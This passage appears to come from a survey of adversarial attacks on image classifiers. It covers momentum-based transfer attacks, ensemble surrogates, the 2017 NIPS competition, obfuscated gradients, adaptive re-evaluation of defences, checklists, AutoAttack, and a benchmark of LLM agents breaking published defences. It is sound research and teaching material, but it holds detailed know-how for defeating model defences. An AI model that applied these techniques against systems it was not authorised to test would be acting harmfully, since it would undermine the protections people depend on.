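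On newer architectures, MI-FGSM still transfers better than FGSM, and I-FGSM still transfers worst. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, built adversarial images on a ResNet-50 and tested them on seven other networks, four of them vision transformers, and on five defences. They report average success rates of 30.3% for FGSM, 27.7% for I-FGSM and 38.3% for MI-FGSM. Those averages include the ResNet-50, where the iterative attacks succeed almost every time. Without it, they are 28.7%, 21.7% and 33.1%, so I-FGSM falls further behind and MI-FGSM's lead over FGSM shrinks to about four points. Against one transformer, ViT, the three rates are 11.9%, 7.5% and 14.5%. MI-FGSM has become the base for stronger transfer attacks.

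### Attacking several models at once

An image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one. Dong and colleagues combined K surrogates by averaging their logits, with weights wₖ that add up to 1, and then ran the attack as if on a single network:

l(x) = Σₖ wₖ · lₖ(x)

Attacks that fused the networks' logits transferred better to every held-out network than attacks that averaged their probabilities or losses. With Inception v3 held out, for example, MI-FGSM succeeded on 87.9% of images with fused logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses.

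"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" attributes the advantage of fusing logits to the finer detail they contain, but the formulas also suggest a more specific reason. Suppose two networks choose between two labels. On the first, the true label's logit leads by 6, and on the second, the wrong label's logit already leads by 1. The gradient of the averaged loss weights each network by one minus its probability for the true label, which is 0.0025 for the first and 0.73 for the second, so nearly all the weight goes to the network that is already wrong. Fusing the logits with equal weights gives both networks' logit differences the same weight in the gradient, so the attack keeps working on the network that is still correct.

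The success rates on held-out networks, with the other three undefended networks as surrogates and fused logits, were:

| Held-out network | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

With three surrogates instead of one, I-FGSM transfers better than FGSM to every network in the table. The extra surrogates also improve I-FGSM's transfer more than momentum does. Against Inception v3, I-FGSM succeeded 35.8% of the time with Inception v4 as the only surrogate. Adding momentum raised this to 65.6%, while adding two more surrogates without momentum raised it to 72.1%.

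Dong and colleagues then tested the three defended networks, which they considered the most robust ImageNet models of the time. They held out each one in turn and attacked the other six networks together for 20 iterations, without using the held-out network's weights. MI-FGSM fooled the held-out networks on 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of images, at least twice the rate of I-FGSM in each case.

### Why momentum might help

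Dong and colleagues attribute the improvement to steadier step directions. They argue that these carry the image past maxima specific to the surrogate and also increase the ℓ2 norm of the total change, which may itself help.

"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" measured steadiness as the cosine similarity between successive perturbations and found it higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. The algorithm nearly guarantees this result. With μ = 1, the tenth gradient is added to the sum of the nine before it, so it usually changes the direction only slightly. The measurement confirms that momentum steadies the attack, but it does not show that steadier attacks transfer better. FGSM never changes direction, yet it transfers worse than MI-FGSM. Raising μ above 1 lowered the success rate, even though it should make the steps steadier still.

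*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports that gradients have a cosine similarity of almost zero until the momentum converges, and attributes I-FGSM's overfitting to this randomness. This is again a correlation, but it suggests that momentum has little time to build up in ten steps.

The argument about escaping poor maxima assumes that networks learn similar decision boundaries, but that each also has small exceptional regions where an image fools only that network. I-FGSM greedily follows the latest gradient and can get stuck in one. Success rates on the surrogate can't test this, because I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both reach nearly 100% there. The argument is compatible with Mądry and colleagues' finding that the maxima PGD reaches have similar losses, since two maxima can be equally high on the surrogate and very different on another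 network. The ensemble results are better evidence, because an image in a region peculiar to one network is unlikely to fool three at once, and with three surrogates I-FGSM no longer transferred worse than FGSM. The ℓ2 tests are weaker evidence, because even with six surrogates the one-step attack transferred better than the iterative one to four of the seven held-out networks.

The length of the change cannot be the main reason MI-FGSM transfers better, because FGSM already produces almost the longest change that the ℓ∞ ball allows, and MI-FGSM still transferred about 20 points better from Inception v3 to Inception v4. Length may still explain part of I-FGSM's weaker transfer, since a pixel whose changes keep reversing direction ends near its original value.

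Tao and colleagues propose that I-FGSM optimises the surrogate's loss badly, which is almost the opposite of overfitting. The sign step moves a pixel by α however small its gradient is, so near a maximum the pixel overshoots and swings back and forth. They replaced the sign with a rule under which each pixel's step can only get smaller, and report that transfer became higher and more stable. This supports the idea that the constant step does harm. Their convergence proof is weaker evidence about transfer, since it assumes that the loss is concave throughout the ball and concerns only the surrogate. The constant step also cannot explain why I-FGSM, with the same step rule, overtakes FGSM when it attacks several networks.

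*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) measures interactions between parts of the perturbation, meaning the share of the effect that arises only when the parts act together. It proves that momentum produces smaller interactions than plain iteration, and *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) extends the result to eleven other methods. A perturbation whose parts work independently should be less fragile when the network changes. But the proofs leave out the sign and clipping operations, so they don't strictly cover MI-FGSM as people run it. *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (2018) gives a different explanation, that I-FGSM changes the label while hardly disturbing the network's internal representation of the image, and momentum keeps that disturbance large.

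The case that plain iteration overfits a single surrogate is therefore fairly good, but nobody has isolated how momentum prevents it.

### Momentum on the surrogate itself

Success rates near 100% also don't show which attack is faster. In *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) counted how many iterations white-box attacks needed to reach a chosen target label. They used 1,000 MNIST images with ε = 0.3 and 250 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 (12.75 levels), and tuned each attack's settings by grid search.

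| Attack | MNIST: success | MNIST: average iterations | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.5% | 1 | 1.2% | 1 |
| PGD | 100% | 6.2 | 100% | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 4.0 | 100% | 5.0 |

Momentum reduced the number of iterations by about a third on MNIST and by over two fifths on ImageNet. Tuning gave PGD and MI-FGSM the same step sizes, 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on ImageNet, so momentum accounts for most of the difference. The ImageNet step is more than half the perturbation budget ε, whereas Dong and colleagues used ε/10 for transfer attacks.

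Both networks were undefended, and both attacks eventually succeeded on every image. The experiment therefore shows that momentum finds an adversarial input sooner, but it cannot show whether momentum succeeds on images where PGD fails, which is what matters for measuring robust accuracy. Later white-box attacks did use momentum, including APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack.

### Weak targeted transfer

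Making another network output a chosen label remained very difficult. Dong and colleagues considered it impossible with one surrogate on ImageNet, so their targeted tests used six surrogates and a budget of 48 levels. Both MI-FGSM and I-FGSM produced the target label almost every time on the surrogates themselves. When one of the four undefended networks was held out, MI-FGSM produced the target label on it in 11.4% to 17.6% of cases, compared with 3.3% to 9.0% for I-FGSM. On the defended networks, MI-FGSM's success rate stayed below 1%.

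More iterations improve targeted transfer only a little. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) ran targeted MI-FGSM with a logit-based loss for up to 400 iterations in four transfer tests. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 3.4% after 10 iterations and from 0.1% to 6.3% after 400. Untargeted transfer only requires the target network to misclassify the image, and networks can misclassify the same image as different classes.

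### The rules of the competition

Dong and colleagues entered MI-FGSM in a contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference (now NeurIPS). *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. The contest had three tracks, for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. Attackers could not see or query the defences.

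The organisers collected new images that fit ImageNet's classes, so that no one could have trained on them. They gave 1,000 to the teams for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final round. Each program received images in batches of 100 and had 500 seconds per batch. For each batch, the organisers set ε at random to 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels and passed the value to the attack. They then projected the attack's output into the ℓ∞ ball, so no team could gain by exceeding ε.

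An untargeted attack scored one point each time a defence misclassified one of its images. With D as the set of defences and N as the number of images, the final score was

score = (number of misclassifications) / (|D| · N)

A targeted attack scored only when the defence returned the chosen label, and a defence scored for each attacked image it classified correctly. If an attack fools one defence on 90 of 100 images and another on 20, its score is the average, 0.55. The organisers also computed a worst-case score, which would be 0.20 here, but did not use it for the ranking.

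### The winning entries

The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. Dong and colleagues' team, TSAIL, won both attack tracks. The table shows the leading untargeted attacks.

| Team | Score | Worst-case score | Median seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL (MI-FGSM) | 0.782 | 0.136 | 423 |
| Sangxia | 0.777 | 0.341 | 421 |
| Stanford & Sun | 0.774 | 0.272 | 497 |
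| iwiwi | 0.769 | 0.135 | 76 |
| toshi_k | 0.756 | 0.332 | 448 |
| FGSM baseline | 0.346 | 0.017 | 17 |

TSAIL's untargeted entry attacked the fused logits of eight public networks, using ten iterations and μ = 1. Four of the networks were trained normally, three were trained with ensemble adversarial training, and the eighth was an Inception v3 trained on its own adversarial images. The eighth had a weight of 0.25/7.25 and the others had 1/7.25 each. Ten iterations through eight networks take 80 backward passes per image. The attack took 423 seconds per batch, which left little time for more iterations, so the time limit may have influenced the choice of ten.

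For the targeted track, TSAIL changed the update. It divided each gradient by its standard deviation instead of its ℓ1 norm, rounded the running total to whole numbers and limited these to the range from −2 to 2:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · Clip₋₂,₂(round(gₜ₊₁))

If three pixels have totals of 0.3, 1.2 and −3.1, the attack leaves the first unchanged, moves the second by α and moves the third by 2α in the opposite direction. A sign step would move all three by α. The entry ran 40 iterations on two networks for budgets below 8 levels, and 20 iterations on five networks for budgets of 8 or more. It scored 0.402, compared with 0.369 for the runner-up and 0.200 for the organisers' best baseline, a plain iterative attack with 20 steps.

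That score is surprisingly high given how badly targeted attacks transfer. TSAIL had seen no targeted transfer in its own tests, so it attacked the networks it expected the defenders to use. It guessed well, because many teams built their defences around the same few public networks. Every targeted attack had a worst-case score of zero, so for each one there was at least one defence against which it never produced the target label.

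### The competition as evidence for momentum

The competition ranking is weak evidence for momentum itself, although MI-FGSM's win is often cited in its favour. Sangxia's entry used iterated FGSM without momentum and finished only 0.0048 behind, or about 24 images out of 5,000 for each defence. It attacked seven networks together and, at each step, averaged the gradients over slightly rotated, scaled and otherwise distorted copies of the image. The iwiwi entry, a neural network trained to produce the changes, finished 0.013 behind. The top entries that Kurakin and colleagues describe all used several surrogate models, and their advantage over the FGSM baseline was far larger than the differences between them. The controlled comparisons between I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are much better evidence of momentum's effect.

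The winner also depends on the scoring method. TSAIL had the highest average score, but Sangxia's attack had the highest worst-case score, two and a half times TSAIL's. An outside analysis that gave extra weight to success against strong defences ranked iwiwi first. The average favours attacks that do well against the typical defence, and many of the defences entered were weak.

The scores only partly measure transfer to unknown models. The defences that finished first, second and fourth all included networks with ensemble adversarial training of the kind TSAIL had attacked directly, and added steps such as denoising, random resizing or a smoothing filter. An attack's success on them is therefore partly white-box. The scores also include images that a defence would have misclassified without any attack, and they combine results from four perturbation budgets, so they are not comparable with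 success rates at ε = 16 alone.

The defence results need at least as much caution. TSAIL also won the defence track, with a network that removes the perturbation before classification. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) reports that the team trained this network on 14 kinds of attack, all at ε = 16. The defence classified 95.3% of the attacked images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under the most damaging attack. The defence with the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th. None of these attacks could compute gradients through the complete defence, so even the worst-case figures are upper bounds on accuracy against a white-box attacker.

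## How too few iterations made weak defences look strong

If an evaluator runs PGD for too few steps, the measured accuracy can be far above the model's robust accuracy, with no sign of the problem in the output. Evaluators can detect the worst cases by comparing the farthest a pixel can move in T steps of size α, which is T × α, with the width of the ℓ∞ ball, which is 2ε.

### How far an attack can travel

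| Attack | Steps × step size | Distance | Width of ball | Distance ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, ε = 16 levels | 20 × 1 | 20 | 32 | 0.63 |
| MI-FGSM, ε = 16 levels | 10 × 1.6 | 16 | 32 | 0.50 |
| PGD on MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 40 × 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| PGD on CIFAR-10, ε = 8 levels, 7 steps | 7 × 2 | 14 | 16 | 0.88 |
| PGD on CIFAR-10, ε = 8 levels, 20 steps | 20 × 2 | 40 | 16 | 2.50 |

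I-FGSM and MI-FGSM start from the clean image, so a pixel has to move only ε to reach the edge of its allowed range, and ε is the furthest MI-FGSM can move it. With a random start, a pixel may have to move up to 2ε, the full width of the range. If the gradient's sign never changes, T steps of size α leave a fraction 1 − Tα/(2ε) of pixels short of the edge, which is one eighth for the 7-step attack on CIFAR-10.

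The formula gives a third for the MNIST attack, but this overstates the problem because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white. For those pixels, the legal brightness range cuts the width of the ball roughly in half, to about 0.3, which 40 steps can cross. Mądry and colleagues still measured a lower accuracy with 100 steps, so the shorter attack was limited by more than the distance it could travel.

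An attack can reach the edge long before the loss stops rising, because the best direction for one pixel depends on where the others are. Let u and v be the changes to two pixels, as fractions of ε, and suppose that they raise the loss by

0.1u + 0.2v − 0.3uv

At the clean image both slopes are positive, so FGSM moves to the corner u = v = 1, where the loss is no higher than at the start. An attack with small steps does better because the slope for u becomes negative once both pixels have moved a third of the way to the edge. From there, the attack decreases u while still increasing v. It ends at u = −1 and v = 1, where the loss has risen by 0.40, the maximum in this ball. To get there, u has to move a total of 5/3 of ε. If the steps add up to only ε, the attack stops with u at −1/3, and the loss rises by only 0.27.

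In a real image thousands of pixels interact in this way, and an attack may need to travel many times the width of the ball. Xie, Wu and colleagues measured this on ImageNet in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018). They trained networks on 30-step PGD images and added blocks that smooth the internal feature maps, then attacked them at ε = 16 levels with random targets and up to 2,000 steps. The table shows accuracy under attack.

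| Network | 10 steps of 1.6 | 100 steps of 1 | 2,000 steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 52.5% | | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with smoothing blocks | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| The same, with simplified blocks | 52.1% | 36.8% | |
| Winner of a 2018 defence competition | 56.0% | 40.4% | |

Accuracy fell by another 2.9 points between 100 and 2,000 steps, even though 100 steps are enough to cross the ball's full width three times. It levelled off only between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The number of steps also changed the ranking: the competition winner, a larger network that also uses smoothing blocks, was 0.3 points ahead of the ResNet-152 with smoothing blocks at 10 steps but 5.1 points behind it at 100.

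All these figures are for attacks with random targets, which are easier to defend against than untargeted attacks, even at 2,000 steps. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, an untargeted attack with the same number of steps left far lower accuracy.

### One-step training and misleading gradients

Attacks with too few steps overstate a network's robustness most when training has made its gradients misleading. The ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step least-likely images resisted that attack but failed against the iterative version. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Training on one-step images lowers the network's loss on those images, which can happen in two ways. The network can become robust throughout the ball, or its loss surface can bend near each training image so that the gradient there no longer points to the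 harmful changes.

The measurements support the second explanation. On an Inception v3 with ordinary training, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss an iterative attack found, but on the network with one-step adversarial training it reached only 7%. The adversarially trained network had larger gradients on average (0.17 against 0.10), so its loss had not become flat.

The researchers then added a small random step before the gradient step. With a budget of 16 levels, the new attack moves every pixel up or down by 8 at random, computes the gradient at the resulting image and moves every pixel by another 8. The table gives error rates.

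| Attack, ε = 16 levels | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One-step least-likely | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| The same, built on an Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one-step least-likely | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two-step least-likely | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The adversarially trained network made more errors on adversarial images built using a different network than on images built using its own gradients, a clear sign of masking. Adding a random step to the attack raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8% without computing any extra gradients. The random step also raised errors more than a second gradient step did, so the gradient at the clean image was less useful than a random direction. On the normally trained network, the attack with two gradient steps was stronger than the one with a random step.

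As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, the defence that TSAIL later attacked in the 2017 competition. Some of the training images come from other networks, whose gradients the network in training cannot distort. For an Inception v3, the highest error rate under their transfer attacks fell from 40.8% to 34.0%. The defence improved robustness only to transfer attacks. White-box iterative attacks and one-step attacks with the random step fooled the new networks about as often as the old one.

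### Nine defences from one conference

In these cases the masking was something the network had learned. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner looked at defences whose design itself spoils the gradient. They re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose authors had all argued for white-box robustness. Seven had what the researchers named obfuscated gradients, with three causes:

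- **Operations without a useful derivative**, such as rounding. The remedy is BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which runs the defence exactly on the forward pass and puts a smooth substitute in place of the problem step on the backward pass.
- **Randomness**, which gives a different gradient each time. The remedy is EOT (expectation over transformation), which averages the gradient over many random draws at every step.
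- **Very long computations**, such as a loop that cleans the image before classification, in which gradients shrink to nothing or explode. The remedy is to rewrite the problem in other variables or to use BPDA.

Thermometer encoding shows how the first kind works. With ten levels, it turns a brightness of 0.66 into six ones followed by four zeros. A small change in brightness usually leaves this code unchanged, so the true gradient is zero and ordinary PGD makes no progress, however many steps it takes. BPDA replaces the jumps in the encoding with ramps on the backward pass, which gives the attack a nonzero gradient to follow.

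| Defence | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy in the re-test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image first (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0.0% | EOT |
| Pixel removal and image quilting (ImageNet) | over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |

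The first four rows use a budget of 0.031, and the last row uses an ℓ2 limit. The re-tests ran for 100 to 10,000 iterations, as many as each attack needed to converge. Stochastic activation pruning, another of the seven defences, switches off parts of the network at random. Its original authors had tried only one gradient step against it. An attack that averaged ten gradients at each step reduced its accuracy to 0%.

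In the second row, adding the encoding to PGD training made the network less robust, since PGD training alone still had 47% accuracy in the same re-test. The network with the encoding had trained on images from an attack that worked badly against the encoding, and it never learned to resist better attacks. PGD training was one of the two defences without obfuscated gradients. The other was also a form of adversarial training, and its own paper reported only 16% accuracy at half the budget.

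### Adversarial logit pairing

A defence can also fail simply because the original attack stopped too early. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed one for ImageNet in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). It trains the network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version:

minimise L(x, y) + λ · D(f(x), f(x + δ*))

Here f gives the logits, D measures the distance between them, δ* is the change the attack finds, and λ weights the second term. They reported 27.9% accuracy under a targeted white-box attack at ε = 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues.

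The released evaluation code for adversarial logit pairing used 20 PGD steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, raised this to 100, and accuracy dropped substantially. They then ran their own PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen target label for 98.6% of the images. An untargeted version reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

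Plots of the loss around test images suggest why 20 steps were not enough. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss bumpier and lower close to the image, which slowed PGD at first. With more steps the attack still succeeded, and at this budget the defended network was no more accurate under attack than one with ordinary training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues more generally that if an attack takes ten seconds on one model and one second on another, the first model is not more robust.

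Engstrom and colleagues attacked the models that the defence's creators had released. The creators accepted the result but said that the original figure of 27.9% came from other, unreleased models, so the re-test does not fully explain that figure.

### What steps, restarts and adapted attacks each repair

By 2020, nearly all papers proposing new defences included an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they examined, using already well-known techniques. They also reported their intermediate attempts, which show how much each fix to an attack contributes.

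One of the thirteen, Ensemble Diversity, trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, in the hope that one image will not fool them all. Its authors reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. The re-test strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
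| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack repeated | 0% |

The biggest improvement came from tripling the step size, which required no extra gradients. Ten steps of ε/10 can travel only half the width of the ball, while ten steps three times as large can cross it. Adding steps helped up to 250 but made no difference beyond that. Restarts then found adversarial inputs for another 3% of the images. PGD never fooled the network on the last 7%, but the Brendel & Bethge attack did. It starts at a misclassified image far from the original and follows the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original.

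The original evaluation was less thorough than it looked, because I-FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM are so similar that when one fails the others probably will too. I-FGSM had also tended to do better than PGD, which Tramèr and colleagues found odd, since the two differ only in where they start. The reason may be that ten steps of ε/10 can move a pixel by at most ε. If the gradient's sign stays the same, that is enough for I-FGSM to take every pixel from its clean value to the edge of the allowed range. PGD starts from a random point, so half the pixels fall short, and the average pixel ends only 0.75ε from its clean value in the intended direction.

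More steps don't help when the gradient is uninformative. The defence k-Winners-Take-All keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so the loss consists of small plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The gradient gives the slope of the current plateau but no information about the next one. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, compared with 20 to 40 in the defence's original paper. The loss jumped up and down without rising reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial inputs only by chance.

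To solve this problem, the attack averaged gradients. At each of 100 steps, it computed the gradient at 20,000 random points around the current image and followed the mean, which reflects how the loss changes across many plateaus. Accuracy at ε = 8/255 fell from the reported 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version with adversarial training. The attack needs two million gradients per image, but a plain PGD attack that used the same number for extra steps would still follow plateau slopes.

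Another defence lost most of its reported accuracy when the attack was adapted to it, and more when the attack was repeated from several starting points. The defence was an ensemble in which each network answers a yes-or-no question and the answers together form a code for the class. The original evaluation reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. However, the implementation applied logarithms and exponentials one after another, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing these operations and using a loss based on the logits lowered accuracy to under 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when the re-evaluation also targeted each of the nine wrong classes, ran each attack from five random starts and counted success at any step.

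Restarts need more care with randomised defences, because each new attempt gives the defence another chance to make a mistake unrelated to the attack. One of the thirteen defences misclassified even clean images 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, an unaltered image submitted 20 times has a 64% chance of being misclassified at least once, so an evaluator who counts the best of 20 attempts could record a success without any attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* addresses this for random resizing and activation pruning by also reporting results that count an attack as successful only if the defence is wrong ten times out of ten.

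What the attacker averages also matters. Mixup Inference blends the input with random other images and averages the network's outputs. Its original evaluation averaged the perturbations from several separate PGD attacks, which left about 57% accuracy. Averaging perturbations that each fail usually produces another that fails. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every gradient calculation, 50 steps lowered accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence.

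### Checks and the reasons for them

Carlini and colleagues turned experience of this kind into a checklist in 2019. They included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in several published evaluations. The checks that bear on PGD are mostly comparisons whose outcome is known in advance if the attack works:

| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| Double the number of iterations | If accuracy falls, the attack had not converged. |
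| Compare iterative with one-step attacks | An iterative attack that does worse is probably stuck. |
| Raise ε | A larger ball contains the smaller one, so accuracy should never rise. |
| Remove the limit on ε | The attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so every attack should succeed. |
| Try gradient-free and transfer attacks | A white-box attacker can use these too, so if they do better, the gradients are probably misleading. |
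| Try 10,000 or more random changes | Blind search should not find what a gradient attack misses. |
| Use several random starts | One start may lead to a poor local maximum. |
| Fix a defence's random choices | If the attack fails even then, randomness is not what stops it. |

The ensemble with class codes failed the large-ε test in its own paper, which reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper cited the decline in accuracy as ε grew as evidence against gradient masking, but the decline was too small to support that conclusion.

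For photographs at ε = 8/255, Carlini and colleagues generally expect white-box attacks with a step size of 1/255 to converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, though they cite one case that needed a million. They also see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

When an evaluation uses several attacks, counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it gives a closer estimate of robust accuracy than reporting the strongest attack's result. Suppose attack A fools a model on images 1 to 40 out of 100, and attack B fools it on images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, so reporting the stronger one also gives 60%. Both attacks fail only on images 71 to 100, so the per-image count gives 30%.

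Carlini and colleagues warned against treating the checklist as a form to fill in. The appendix of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), which goes through the checklist item by item, shows how this can go wrong. The paper's evaluation is fairly broad, with 20-step and 100-step PGD, a transfer attack, random search and an attack designed for the model. But its threat model entry includes the claim that the defence does not use masked gradients. That claim has to be established by the attacks, and it doesn't describe what an attacker knows or may do.

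Tramèr and colleagues also advised attackers to start with something simple, include every part of the defence, and choose a loss that is high only when the attack is close to succeeding. They knowingly broke the last rule when attacking a defence that took a majority vote of three networks. They attacked the average of the three probabilities, although a successful attack needs to fool only two of the networks. A hundred steps still reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they saw no need for a better loss.

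These checks all require someone to run extra experiments and interpret them. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, instead looked for warning signs that a program can detect, mostly in the record of the attack itself:

| Warning sign | Likely failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it | A part of the model has no usable derivative | BPDA |
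| The loss varies by 10% or more among points very close to the image | Noisy gradients | Average the gradients |
| The last image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | The software returns the wrong image | Keep the best image |
| The loss is still improving at the end | Too few or too small steps | More or larger steps |
| The image fools a substitute model but not the full defence | The attack ignores part of the defence | Attack the whole defence |
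| The attack fails even without a limit on ε | The attack is stuck in a flat region | Change the loss |

The fourth sign replaces a judgement about convergence with a number. Pintor and colleagues write the attack as a minimisation and record the lowest loss found so far, L̂. After n steps they compute

D = |L̂(n) − L̂(n − 10)| / (max L̂ − min L̂)

and raise the alarm if D is at least 0.01. If the lowest loss fell from 3.0 to 1.0 during the whole run, and from 1.05 to 1.0 in the last ten steps, D is 0.025 and the attack needs more steps. On Ensemble Diversity, this alarm went off for every image under the original ten steps. Using 100 steps reduced accuracy from 48% to 0%, without restarts or a second kind of attack. The stated budget was 8/255, about three times that of the earlier re-test, which may be why steps were enough.

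The third sign revealed a mistake in the four most popular Python attack libraries. Their versions of PGD returned the last image of the run even if an earlier one had fooled the model. In the original test of k-Winners-Take-All, this discarded a successful attack for 23% of the images.

The sixth sign is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes on six published robust models, and on each model the attack with no limit on perturbation size failed for at least two images out of ten. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. The failures show that the attack can get stuck, but it may get stuck far outside the ball, where this would not affect accuracy at 8/255. The sign is therefore a good reason to try another loss, but only weak evidence that the published figures are wrong. Pintor and colleagues also stress that finding none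 of the signs proves little, because the signs cover only known failures.

### Automated re-testing

Many researchers now meet the checklist's requirements by running AutoAttack. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the 2019 checklist and reports AutoAttack results on 1,024 images. It attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. For a classifier without unusual components, AutoAttack prevents most of the problems in the cases above, because researchers don't have to choose the number of steps.

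However, a fixed attack does not adapt to the defence. Pintor and colleagues compared the two PGD versions used in AutoAttack with attacks they had repaired by hand, using 100 images per defence. The table gives the lower of the two automatic results.

| Defence | Original test | Automatic PGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 28% | 9% |
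| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |

Automatic PGD matched the repaired attack where the only fault was too few steps. Where the defence was noisy or had no usable derivative, automatic PGD overestimated accuracy by 12 to 50 points. The JPEG defence has no gradient, so automatic PGD had to attack the undefended network, and the resulting images were transferred to the defended one. This fits the view of Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack.

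Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents (language models that can run code and react to the results) could break published defences by themselves. They started with over 600,000 papers and ended with 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers, since most of the code they tried no longer ran. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. The agent received the code, 1,000 images and a budget, and succeeded if it cut the defended classifier's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unmodified images.

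The best agent on real code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences, or about 21%, and 13 of the 24 exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but fewer of the real defences. The agent worked in four stages, and the count at each one shows where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
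| Obtain a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make FGSM work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

The agent failed on only two defences at the last stage, where the number of steps matters. It failed on 20 because it could not get the defence to run in the required form, and on 18 because it could not obtain a gradient or the gradient was useless. Old software was a particular obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Giving the agent a published paper that explained how to break the defence did not help much.

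Even a perfect agent would score below 100% on this benchmark, because some of the defences use adversarial training, and a model with 87% clean accuracy and 46% accuracy under the best attack counts as unbroken. Carlini and colleagues also caution that a success in the benchmark does not refute the original paper, because they may have simplified the defence or chosen poor settings for it. The results date from March 2025, and coding agents have improved so much since then that the 21% is a poor guide to what they could do in late 2026. The agents already cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Human re-testing has been scarce, and in 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that re-tested earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

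## Step size, loss function and choice of targets, 2019 to 2026

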